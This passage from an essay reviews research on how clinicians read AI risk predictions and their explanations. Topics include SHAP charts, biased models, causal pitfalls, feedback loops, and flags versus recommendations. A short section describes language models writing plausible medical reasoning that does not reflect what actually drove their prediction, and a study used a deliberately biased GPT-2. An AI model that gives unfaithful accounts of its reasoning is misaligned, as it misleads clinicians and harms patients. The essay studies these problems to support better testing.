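| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

For the public, most of the advantage seems to come from the written format, since the two charts scored about the same. The researchers did not test a text version of SHAP because they could not find wording that was both accurate and easy to follow.

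The researchers also tested what people had understood. Finding the most important feature was fairly easy, and 86% of the students got it right at least three times out of four. Participants then had to choose what the percentages meant from four definitions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The students' estimated success rate was about 24% for SHAP and about 39% for Occlusion-1. The Occlusion-1 rate was above chance, but a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two methods. The public did not reliably beat chance with either method.

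People could read the chart without knowing what it measured, although Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the four definitions were abstract and the test may have been too hard. One of the wrong answers was that the percentage is the portion of the risk associated with the feature. A doctor could naturally assume the same, and that assumption leads to the 108-point puzzle. Thieme and colleagues feared that SilverCloud's supporters would over-interpret reasons. This experiment makes that fear more credible, though it involved students and a different tool.

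In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewees who work in cardiovascular care strongly supported SHAP charts, often because the top features matched what they would have expected. One said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. Matching expectations is a poor check on the model, because a model can rely on all the expected features and still give the wrong answer.

### Acceptance is not accuracy

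Many studies of explanations measure whether practitioners accept the model's output or say they trust it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur and colleagues, 2025) tested three displays: results only, results with SHAP, and results with an added clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice more with the clinical explanation than with either other display. Acceptance also correlated positively with their trust, their satisfaction and how usable they found the system.

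This real effect on behaviour suggests that SHAP charts need translating for clinical use. But greater acceptance is an improvement only if the extra advice clinicians accept is mostly correct. Suppose a model is right for 80 patients in 100, and a new explanation leads clinicians to adopt its answer in 20 more cases, regardless of whether it is right. They will adopt about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Whether patients benefit depends on how often the clinicians' own answers were right in those 20 cases, which acceptance figures don't measure.

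*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explained advice, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was right. In such a study, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will make them more accurate, including an explanation with no useful content. The experiment still shows that explanations can help people accept good advice, but it cannot show whether people would resist bad advice.

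Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. For each of nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

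Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level when they used the standard model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they used a biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. The biased model's explanations should have helped, because they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes. Clinicians either missed this clue or did not know how far to discount the prediction.

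If explanations leave the loss at about 11 points, a hospital's gains and losses from using the model would cancel out when roughly three predictions in ten were biased. Few hospitals would knowingly use a model that bad, but a model can be that bad for one group of patients and good for the rest. The clinicians also worked from written cases, and some might have caught the error if they had been able to go back and examine the patient.

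Results from brain imaging are similar but less dramatic. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without help, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a map of the parts of the scan that had influenced the model. The prediction accounted for most of the benefit, raising their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

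### Catching the model's mistakes

The best argument for showing reasons is that they let practitioners catch mistakes. If Mr Ames's display lists a lactate result that is three days old or belongs to another patient, his doctor can spot the problem, which the 40% figure alone would not reveal, and discard the prediction.

The best-known critique of this argument is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021). They hold that current methods are too unreliable to justify individual decisions. They also point out that an explanation shows what the model based its result on but not whether that was a good reason, so readers have to judge this themselves and tend to assume that it was. They would rather have developers test models thoroughly on new patients, and they see explanations mainly as a tool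 for developers auditing a model. Rahman and colleagues similarly worry that explanations can convincingly justify wrong predictions and so increase unwarranted trust in the model.

The theorems support the critique's point about reliability, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports its point about readers. The critique therefore looks largely right about using these reasons to judge whether a model's reasoning is sound. It is weaker against using them to check the inputs. A doctor can spot an out-of-date lactate result without knowing what 17.5 points means, as long as she sees the value, its date and some indication that it affected the prediction. At Utrecht, the program sometimes guessed the type of operation, and displaying "abdominal surgery (estimated)" would have let an anaesthetist correct the guess at once.

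Nobody can check a hundred inputs for errors during an appointment, so attribution helps by putting the influential ones first. The order can be approximate. If one method ranks creatinine third and another ranks it fifth, the doctor loses very little, though the same disagreement would be serious if she were using the order to diagnose the patient. Researchers could test this use by planting errors in records, some in influential features, and counting how many errors practitioners catch with only the prediction, with a plain list of inputs, and with a ranked list. Comparing the two lists would show whether the attributions add anything.

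The answer may depend on the clinician's experience. Some clinicians in the Australian interviews thought junior staff would need explanations most, because they are still learning to reason about patients. Juniors are also less likely to recognise a bad reason. If they learned from a display that low bone density suggests pneumonia, the error would continue to harm their judgement in later shifts.

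### Adding clinical context

Some designers have tried to make reasons easier to check and use by connecting them to the patient's record or to medical knowledge. Barda and colleagues (2020) used the patient's record in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*. Their final display puts the predicted risk and the baseline risk at the top, so the reader can see the difference that the reasons explain. A chart below shows groups of features, which the reader can open to see the individual features. A table gives each feature's value and its contribution to the risk. Graphs show laboratory results and vital signs over time and mark the points that the model used.

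This deals with several of the problems above. The visible baseline makes clear what "higher" is relative to, and the groups avoid some arbitrary rankings among correlated tests. A doctor who doubts a result can see on the graph whether it was a single odd measurement or part of a trend. But all this is a lot to look at, so it would suit a doctor reviewing a complicated patient better than a supporter with 10 minutes for each case.

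In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (2023), Chari, Acharya and colleagues took the second approach, with a model that predicts whether people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. Doctors who see such a prediction tend to ask what it means for this patient's care, which they cannot learn from a list of features. The researchers used language models such as BERT, which are much smaller than today's chatbots, to find answers about the patient, the predicted risk and the features behind it in the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines. Four medical experts reviewed the results for 175 questions about 20 typical patients and found value in the added context.

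Because the answers come from a published guideline, a doctor can look up the passage and see whether it applies. Four experts called the approach valuable, which is evidence of its appeal, but the study did not test whether doctors made better decisions with it.

One of the sample questions in the paper is what the patient's A1C was when the model made the prediction. A1C is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The answer is useful, but the kidney model used only diagnoses, age group and sex. A doctor who sees a high A1C next to a high predicted risk may assume that the A1C explains the prediction. She may then count the A1C twice, or think the model has already taken it into account. A display with added context should separate what the model used from other information about the patient.

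The model in the Danish therapy tool retains more of the context. Its developers designed the neural network to combine each questionnaire's answers into a score, much as psychologists already do, and the display lists the features that support a suggestion beside those that count against it. Kelly and colleagues interviewed five of the clinic's nine screening psychologists, who found this similar to their own reasoning. They were willing to rely on the tool for low-risk work, such as preparing for a patient's first interview, if safety checks for suicide risk were in place.

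Listing reasons both for and against a prediction is a good idea in any display that gives reasons, since listing only those in favour makes every prediction look well supported. The study examined only trust, so it is unknown whether a two-sided list makes psychologists more accurate. The model had also learned from past choices by the clinic's own psychologists, so any agreement with them partly reflects its training.

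### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now produce reasons for a risk prediction that read like a colleague's. They can do this in two quite different ways, which carry different risks.

One approach uses an ordinary model to make the prediction, SHAP to divide it among the inputs, and a language model to turn the result into sentences. Those sentences can claim more than the numbers support, even when the numbers are correct. "Raised lactate accounts for 17.5 of the 30 points above baseline" is accurate but hard to use. "His risk is high because his tissues are short of oxygen" is much easier to read, but it states a cause that nobody calculated. Rago and colleagues kept the SHAP results as a chart to avoid misrepresenting them. A language model will add unsupported causes like this one unless its developers prevent it.

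A language model can make or check a prediction as well as give reasons for it. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called REVEAL that estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes from doctors' notes. A large language model reads the notes and gives a prediction with its reasoning, and a smaller model trained on such reasoning checks the prediction.

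A written explanation can convey information from a patient's notes that a bar chart of features can't easily show. For example, high blood sugar after a course of steroids probably comes from the drug, while the same level before any steroids may be an early sign of diabetes. REVEAL found more of the true diabetes cases, but a separate method the team built from the order of events in the notes had the highest accuracy. The researchers also found that systems based on language models behaved inconsistently across demographic groups.

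None of those results shows whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the prediction. A language model can reach a prediction in one way and then write a plausible but different medical argument for it. Developers can test for this by changing the notes. If the text gives a family history of diabetes as the main reason, they can delete the family history and run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, that casts doubt on the stated reason, though other details in the notes may have been enough to produce the same prediction. They can also add an irrelevant detail that shifts the prediction, such as the name of a particular clinic, and check whether the text mentions it.

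A doctor can't do either test from the finished paragraph, and good writing makes the problem worse. A doctor can see when a SHAP chart looks odd, but a language model can give a sensible-sounding reason for almost any prediction. Hur and colleagues found that clinical explanations increased acceptance, and that increase would then apply to wrong predictions as well as right ones.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care doctors and lay people looked at skin images with the help of AI recommendations. In some situations, adding an explanation did more harm than good, possibly because simply being given an explanation persuades people. The study used images rather than risk scores, but a hospital planning to put written reasons beside its predictions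 should first test them on cases where the prediction is wrong.

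## Why a risk estimate does not say which action will help

If SilverCloud's display labels Mr Lowe "unlikely" to improve, it means unlikely with the kind of support that earlier patients received. The label doesn't show whether telephone calls or face-to-face therapy would help him. Every prediction discussed so far has the same limit, because P(Y = 1 | X = x) describes past patients under whatever care they got.

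A practitioner choosing a treatment needs a different quantity, P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(A = a)). This is how often the outcome would occur if every patient with those features received action a. The "do" marks an action that somebody takes, as opposed to one that merely appears in the records. A treatment effect is the difference between two such probabilities:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(A = treat)) − P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(A = don't treat))

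Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients, and the outcome is death.

| | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Treatment effect | Deaths prevented per 100 such patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40% | 36% | −4 points | 4 |
| Patient B | 15% | 5% | −10 points | 10 |

Ranking by risk puts patient A first, although patient B gains more than twice as much.

A model built from ordinary records might not show these risks. If doctors had treated half of the patients like A and nine in ten of those like B, chosen at random within each group, the records would show a risk of 38% for A and 6% for B. B needs the treatment more, but she would appear to be at low risk because nearly everyone like her received it.

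In *The risks of risk assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call such figures risks "under current care" and give QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, as an example. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up. Someone's estimated risk may therefore be low partly because similar people went on to take statins.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of this problem, from an American project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of their methods produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

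Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. A naive reader would have seen the low predicted risk and sent these patients home, taking away the care that had lowered their risk.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake about asthma, because the patients with asthma would have received intensive care too. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with a c statistic of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. The researchers knew ways to correct a neural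 network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that they hadn't found.

Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to fit a model with a separate graph for each feature. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a feature's term from the model or redraw its graph by hand.

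This repair removes the dangerously low risk estimate for asthmatics, but it doesn't show how risky it would be to treat them at home. If hardly any asthmatics in the records stayed at home, the expert has to guess the new weight. The repair also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Every doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs, but they could easily mistake a misleading pattern in an obscure blood test for a discovery.

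Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair before doctors use it to decide how to treat patients.

### "The risk would be lower if"

Some displays list the features behind a prediction and also state how the result would change if one of them were different. Such a statement is called a counterfactual explanation. An example is "With a systolic blood pressure of 130 instead of 150, this patient's risk would be 9% instead of 12%." To produce it, the software changes the input and runs the model again. The sentence correctly describes how the model's output changes, but most people would read it as a reason to lower the patient's blood pressure.

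Using a risk estimate to choose an action can go badly wrong, as a New Zealand model called PREDICT shows. Its developers used the records of more than 400,000 people to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure drugs and has a systolic pressure of 120, and got a risk of 11%. When they changed only the drug entry to "no", the risk was 8%. A practitioner given an automatic explanation would read that her risk would be lower if she weren't taking the drugs.

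The likely reason is confounding, where something affects both who gets a treatment and who has the outcome. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, and that history raises the risk of heart disease even when the current reading is normal. PREDICT does not include the history, so taking the drugs serves as a proxy for it. A separate model built from untreated people would not help, because it would give this woman about the same 8%.

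A model can also mislead by including too many variables. In a study of covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so part of the harm from smoking was probably counted as an effect of respiratory disease. The researchers had warned against interpreting the results causally. Van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers nevertheless thought at first that smoking was protective, and that France almost left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

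Highlighting only features that a patient can change doesn't solve this. It may make things worse, since a list of modifiable features looks even more like a list of things to do. The amount of evidence a sentence needs depends on its wording:

| Wording | What the developers need to know |
|---|---|
| "Blood pressure raised this estimate." | How the model calculates, and the baseline |
| "The model would give 9% for a similar patient with a pressure of 130." | How the model calculates |
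| "Lowering her pressure to 130 would reduce her risk to 9%." | The effect of lowering blood pressure on heart disease in patients like her |
| "This drug would reduce her risk to 9%." | The effect of this drug in patients like her |

The third sentence moves from describing the model to giving advice. High blood pressure does cause heart disease, so the advice may be good, but the 9% figure still needs evidence that an ordinary prediction model can't provide. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) similarly point out in *Precision psychiatry* that entering a hypothetical treatment into such a model does not give the risk under that treatment.

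### How a prediction can make itself true

Once practitioners act on a model, they change the outcomes that it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this can hide harm. Their example is a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. With invented figures, it works like this:

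1. The hospital has always given radiotherapy to everyone. After six months, 60 of every 100 patients with slow-growing tumours are alive, and 40 of every 100 with fast-growing tumours.
2. Researchers build a model from these records. It correctly predicts survival of 60% and 40%.
3. The hospital decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, on the theory that they will live long enough to make the side effects worthwhile.
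4. Radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. In this example it does nothing for the survival of patients with slow-growing ones, so 60 in 100 of them still survive. Only 20 in 100 patients with fast-growing tumours now do.
5. The hospital checks the model. If the two groups are the same size, its c statistic has risen from 0.60 to 0.71, because the groups' outcomes are now further apart.

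For every 200 patients, 20 more have died, and the most common measure of performance has improved.

A calibration check would reveal a problem here, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a common response to poor calibration is to update the model with recent data. The updated model would correctly predict 20%, putting these patients even further from qualifying for radiotherapy.

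*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts that he has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so he doesn't get it and dies. After several years of excluding such patients, the hospital retrains the model, and it predicts a 0% chance for them. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital can't find out because it hasn't been giving them ECMO.

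This loss of information matters even when the prediction does not cause the death. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where acting on a prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. If a patient would have died on ECMO anyway, withholding it did not cause his death, but his death still looks like evidence that the prediction was right. Similarly, if a SilverCloud supporter gave up on a patient after a poor prediction, as some supporters feared colleagues might, a poor outcome would falsely appear to confirm the prediction.

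### How a useful prediction can look wrong

A model can seem less accurate when its warnings work. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts which ward patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Suppose it correctly predicts a 40% risk for one group and a 10% risk for another group of the same size. Doctors give the high-risk group fluids and hydrocortisone, and only 15% develop low blood pressure. The model now seems to overestimate risk, and its c statistic falls from 0.70 to 0.56, so a hospital that judged it by accuracy might switch it off.

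Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then either the treatments have not changed or they have changed only where they make no difference to the outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes a little too far. If the hospital had instead stopped radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects.

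The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital, which previously treated everyone or no one, now treats everyone above a threshold. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictions also appeared with ordinary-sized treatment effects, sometimes with a rise of more than 0.1 in the c statistic. These results show that the problem can occur under realistic conditions, but not how many hospitals have it.

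Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to some practitioners at random, as the SilverCloud trial did. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is less reliable, because other things change at the same time. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that trials are the best test, but point out that they can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

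### Showing which treatments the forecast assumes

One remedy is to tell the practitioner what care the prediction assumes. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that does this for intensive care. From the first 24 hours of a patient's stay, it predicts the risk of dying in the unit and the probability of receiving each of 13 treatments, such as ventilation, blood transfusion and drugs to raise blood pressure. The data came from 18,335 stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

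One paper compares two men in their early eighties who had just had heart bypass surgery. Both had very low predicted risks of death. For one, the model predicted treatment with diuretics, which remove excess fluid. For the other, it gave much higher probabilities of a transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, and he later had a more complicated stay. A doctor who saw only the risks of death would think the men were in much the same position.

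In the pneumonia case, a display like this could have read "Risk of death: low. Expected care: intensive care unit." That would be hard to mistake for advice to send the patient home, but it still wouldn't show the risk at home. Loreaux and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that some surgical patients might have been at much higher risk without the expected treatment, but their model does not estimate how much higher. A treatment can appear on the list because it will save the patient or because doctors often give it to similar patients.

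The remedy also requires that the list include the treatments that matter, that the model predict them well, and that the practitioner's hospital use them much as the Boston hospital did. The model's c statistic was 0.90 for antibiotics but only 0.63 for ventilation, not far above chance. Loreaux and colleagues left testing with clinicians to future work, so it is unknown whether doctors would use 13 extra probabilities sensibly or ignore them.

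### Predicting the outcome of each option

A more ambitious remedy is to estimate P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(A = a)) itself for each treatment under consideration. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. To do it with ordinary records, they need three conditions, which *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) sets out:

- Consistency: the treatment in the records is well defined, and a patient who received it had the outcome that the treatment would produce. "Exercise", for instance, could mean many different things.
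- Overlap: patients of every kind had some chance of receiving each option. If every asthmatic went to intensive care, a predicted risk for asthmatics at home would be extrapolation and could be badly wrong.
- No unmeasured confounding: the model accounts for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. PREDICT fails this for blood pressure drugs.

Researchers can look for poor overlap in the data, but they cannot use the data to rule out unmeasured confounding. A randomised trial avoids that problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. But trials are often too small to estimate effects for many kinds of patient, and they exclude many of the people doctors see every day.

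A common compromise is to take a treatment's effect from trials and use it as a fixed value in a model built from patient records. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, show that this can count the treatment's benefit twice when a patient returns. Suppose a woman with a systolic pressure of 140 has a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 12%, and the model predicts 9% if she takes a blood pressure drug. She takes it and her pressure falls to 130. At her next visit, the model lowers her risk once for taking the drug and again for the drop in blood pressure that the drug caused, and may give about 7%.

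The simplest proposed solution is to keep using 140, her last reading before the drug, for as long as she takes it. This gives consistent results but assumes that without it her blood pressure would have stayed at 140, and it becomes impractical when several treatments affect several risk factors. Records also rarely show who changed their diet or took up exercise.

For these cases, Sperrin and colleagues estimate each intervention's effect through the risk factors it changes. An ordinary prediction model estimates the patient's starting risk, and a second, causal model estimates how much a change in her blood pressure or weight would alter that risk. They tried the approach on the records of 4 million people in Britain. The combined model's predictions differed from observed risks by about 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 for a version that used causal effects throughout.

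A tool built this way could estimate what a patient's risk would be if she reached a healthy weight and blood pressure, however she did so. That is a "lower if" statement supported by an argument, but the argument assumes that the researchers know which risk factors affect which others. It also assumes that two interventions with the same effect on blood pressure, such as taking a pill and eating less salt, will have the same effect on heart disease through blood pressure.

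Good calibration can't show whether these assumptions hold. Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody can compare both predicted risks with what happened. Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that researchers have only recently proposed methods for checking such predictions. A display that gives a separate risk for each treatment looks more useful than one that gives a single risk, but practitioners have fewer ways to find out that it is wrong.

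### When an ordinary risk estimate is enough

Seyedsalehi and colleagues reject the claim that risk models are futile or harmful unless they are causal. A non-causal model can identify people at high risk under usual care, and practitioners can then offer them interventions that trials have shown to work on average. OxMIV, for example, estimates the one-year risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness. It doesn't estimate which intervention would help a patient most, but a high estimate can prompt a closer assessment, treatment for drug misuse or more frequent follow-up. Seyedsalehi and colleagues accept that choosing between treatments requires causal methods.

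Their argument works best when a treatment reduces everyone's risk by about the same proportion. If it cut risk by a quarter, patient A's would fall from 40% to 30% and patient B's from 15% to about 11%, so it would be right to treat A first. Van Amsterdam and colleagues expect statins to follow this pattern, with larger benefits for people at higher risk. In the original example, the treatment cut A's risk by only a tenth and B's by two-thirds, as might happen if A's disease were too advanced to respond. Designers who want to use risk to decide who gets a treatment need to know whether it reduces everyone's risk by a similar proportion.

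The argument also applies only to giving extra care to people at high risk, not to withdrawing care from people at low risk. Their risk may be low only because of the care they get, as with the pneumonia patients with asthma.

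## Flags, recommendations and who decides the next step

Designers who have no evidence about which treatment would help a patient can still choose between marking the patient ("high risk") and naming an action ("do this"). The wording affects what practitioners do, even when the underlying model is the same.

### The same advice in two wordings

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American,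 and whether it presented him as Muslim or left out his religion.

One group decided without advice. The other four got advice from either a biased or an unbiased version of the language model GPT-2. Using only 2,000 short sentences, the researchers had trained the biased version to suggest the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. Some participants saw the output as a prescription ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model's output was medical help, the flag groups saw no flag.

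Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-clinicians called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When clinicians received biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men of unstated religion. With biased flags, the odds ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, neither statistically distinguishable from 1.

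The next table shows how much the odds of calling the police rose when the model's output pointed that way.

| Output | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Prescription, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

If clinicians would otherwise call the police in 20 of 100 such cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that number to about 41, and an odds ratio of 1.57 raises it to about 28.

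The two wordings meant nearly the same thing, since the instructions already linked violence to the police. But someone who reads "risk of violence" still has to decide whether this man needs the police, and can check the call summary again. Adam and colleagues think this gave participants enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes.

Another possible explanation is that people pay less attention to flags, whether the flags are right or wrong. This fits the non-experts, who were barely influenced by flags. Clinicians, however, followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones, which looks more like judgement. Adam and colleagues are not certain why, but suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged so many calls.

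The evidence that clinicians follow flags less than prescriptions is stronger than the evidence that flags prevent racial bias. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals shows that the gap for the first claim, between 2.82 and 0.87, is far too large to be chance, while the gap for the second, between 1.54 and 1.12, could easily be chance. The summaries also stated race and religion outright, which may have made participants wary.

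### Right and wrong treatment advice

If flags weaken all advice, display designers need to know how much right recommendations help and how much wrong ones harm. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, measured both with 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 or 1 (best), and each clinician received the score of the drug they chose. The researchers made up the recommendations themselves, with two right ones for every wrong one.

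| Recommendation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |

The fall in accuracy after wrong advice was statistically significant, but the rise after right advice was not. Taken at face value, the loss was about twice the gain, so with two right recommendations for every wrong one, they cancelled out. Average accuracy with advice was 0.356. A model would have to be right more than about two times in three for this kind of advice to help. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had always taken the top recommendation, so they were rejecting a lot of good advice while still losing accuracy when the advice was wrong.

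The experts' scores are a substitute for the truth, because nobody knows which drug would have worked. Some of the low scores may reflect reasonable disagreement with five specialists. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model.

Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured only how far advice changed the dose doctors prescribed. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctors saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the suggestion of a program called the AI Clinician, or that suggestion with the features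 it was based on.

The program's suggestion shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what they prescribed unaided. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted them by 70 ml, which was not statistically significant, though those doses also differed in size from the program's. Adding the features made no real difference (85 ml). Doctors who rated the explanations useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely than doctors who didn't, so asking doctors is a poor way to find out whether a display influences them.

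Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, looked more closely at how such shifts come about. They rebuilt the AI Clinician and had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while treating four patients from real records, with its advice for three of the patients. They chose moments when the program disagreed with what most clinicians had done. Participants chose the same combination of treatments as the program about 42% of the time with the advice on screen and 33% of the time without it.

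Seven clinicians ignored the program in every decision. Three accepted or rejected the recommendation as a whole, and accepted it when they were unsure. Two always accepted at least part of it. The largest group, of twelve, treated the recommendation as negotiable. One of them agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to add some. Another agreed with giving both fluids and a vasopressor, but wanted to give the fluids first and wait a couple of hours before starting the drug.

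This bargaining is the kind of judgement that designers say they want to preserve, but it also produces treatments that nobody has evaluated. The program scores each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A doctor who sees only the highest-scoring combination and changes one of the doses doesn't know how the program would score the result. The program also can't account for a delay of an hour or two, because it works in four-hour blocks. Several clinicians said they wouldn't commit to a risky treatment for four hours without looking at the patient again.

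### The case for naming a next step

A practitioner who gets only a flag has to stop, read it, work out what might be wrong and think of something to do, and that time is wasted if nothing changes as a result. The results above therefore don't settle whether designers should stop at a flag. Sivaraman and colleagues note that hospitals have introduced generally accurate early-warning systems for sepsis without much effect on treatment or outcomes. They think such systems may fail when they give clinicians nothing that is both new and usable. SilverCloud's predictions, which came without advice, did not improve patients' results overall either.

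In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) showed prototypes of an antidepressant tool to primary care clinicians, ten in a first round of interviews and eight in a second. One screen gave the probability that the patient would soon drop out of treatment. Primary care appointments in the United States average about 20 minutes. Many of the clinicians knew little about antidepressants outside the most common class and had trouble getting patients an appointment with a specialist. A dropout warning gives clinicians in that position another problem without helping them address it.

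The clinicians wanted the tool's output connected to what their health system already does. Slides on the study from BIRS, a research station in Canada, list "show a path forward" among the findings. That path could be something other than a choice of drug, such as a button on a dropout warning that books a follow-up call. The clinicians also wanted something they could show to patients, such as two suitable drugs with their side effects, so that clinician and patient could choose together. The researchers did not test whether this would improve patients' outcomes.

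Some experimental evidence supports giving recommendations in emergencies. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 doctors and other providers limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 written cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For each case, the providers had no help, a summary of the important information, or the summary followed by a recommendation. They were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no help, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions.

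That result supports recommendations less strongly than it seems to, because the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation did not differ significantly. Participants also disagreed sharply about the recommendations. Some liked having a check on their own decision, while others thought the advice lacked nuance and could bias them. The recommendation also came at the end of each case, when many participants had already decided. In real cases, information about an injured child keeps arriving, so designers would have to choose between advising early on poor information and advising too late.

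The results of the trauma and hotline experiments are compatible. A recommendation helps more when it is usually right and practitioners have little time to work out the answer, and it does more harm when its errors repeatedly affect the same group of patients. Designers need to know how often the model is wrong, and for which patients, before they choose the wording.

It also matters whose values a recommendation reflects. An antidepressant that works slightly better but causes weight gain may be best for one patient but not another. *Owning Decisions* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that recommending an action always presupposes value judgements of this kind, while a descriptive system leaves more of them to the person using it. The paper adds that descriptions aren't neutral either. For example, someone has to choose the threshold for a flag.

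### Between a flag and an instruction

Designers can also choose something in between. For Mr Lowe, whose PHQ-9 scores have stalled, the possibilities might look like this:

| Display | Example |
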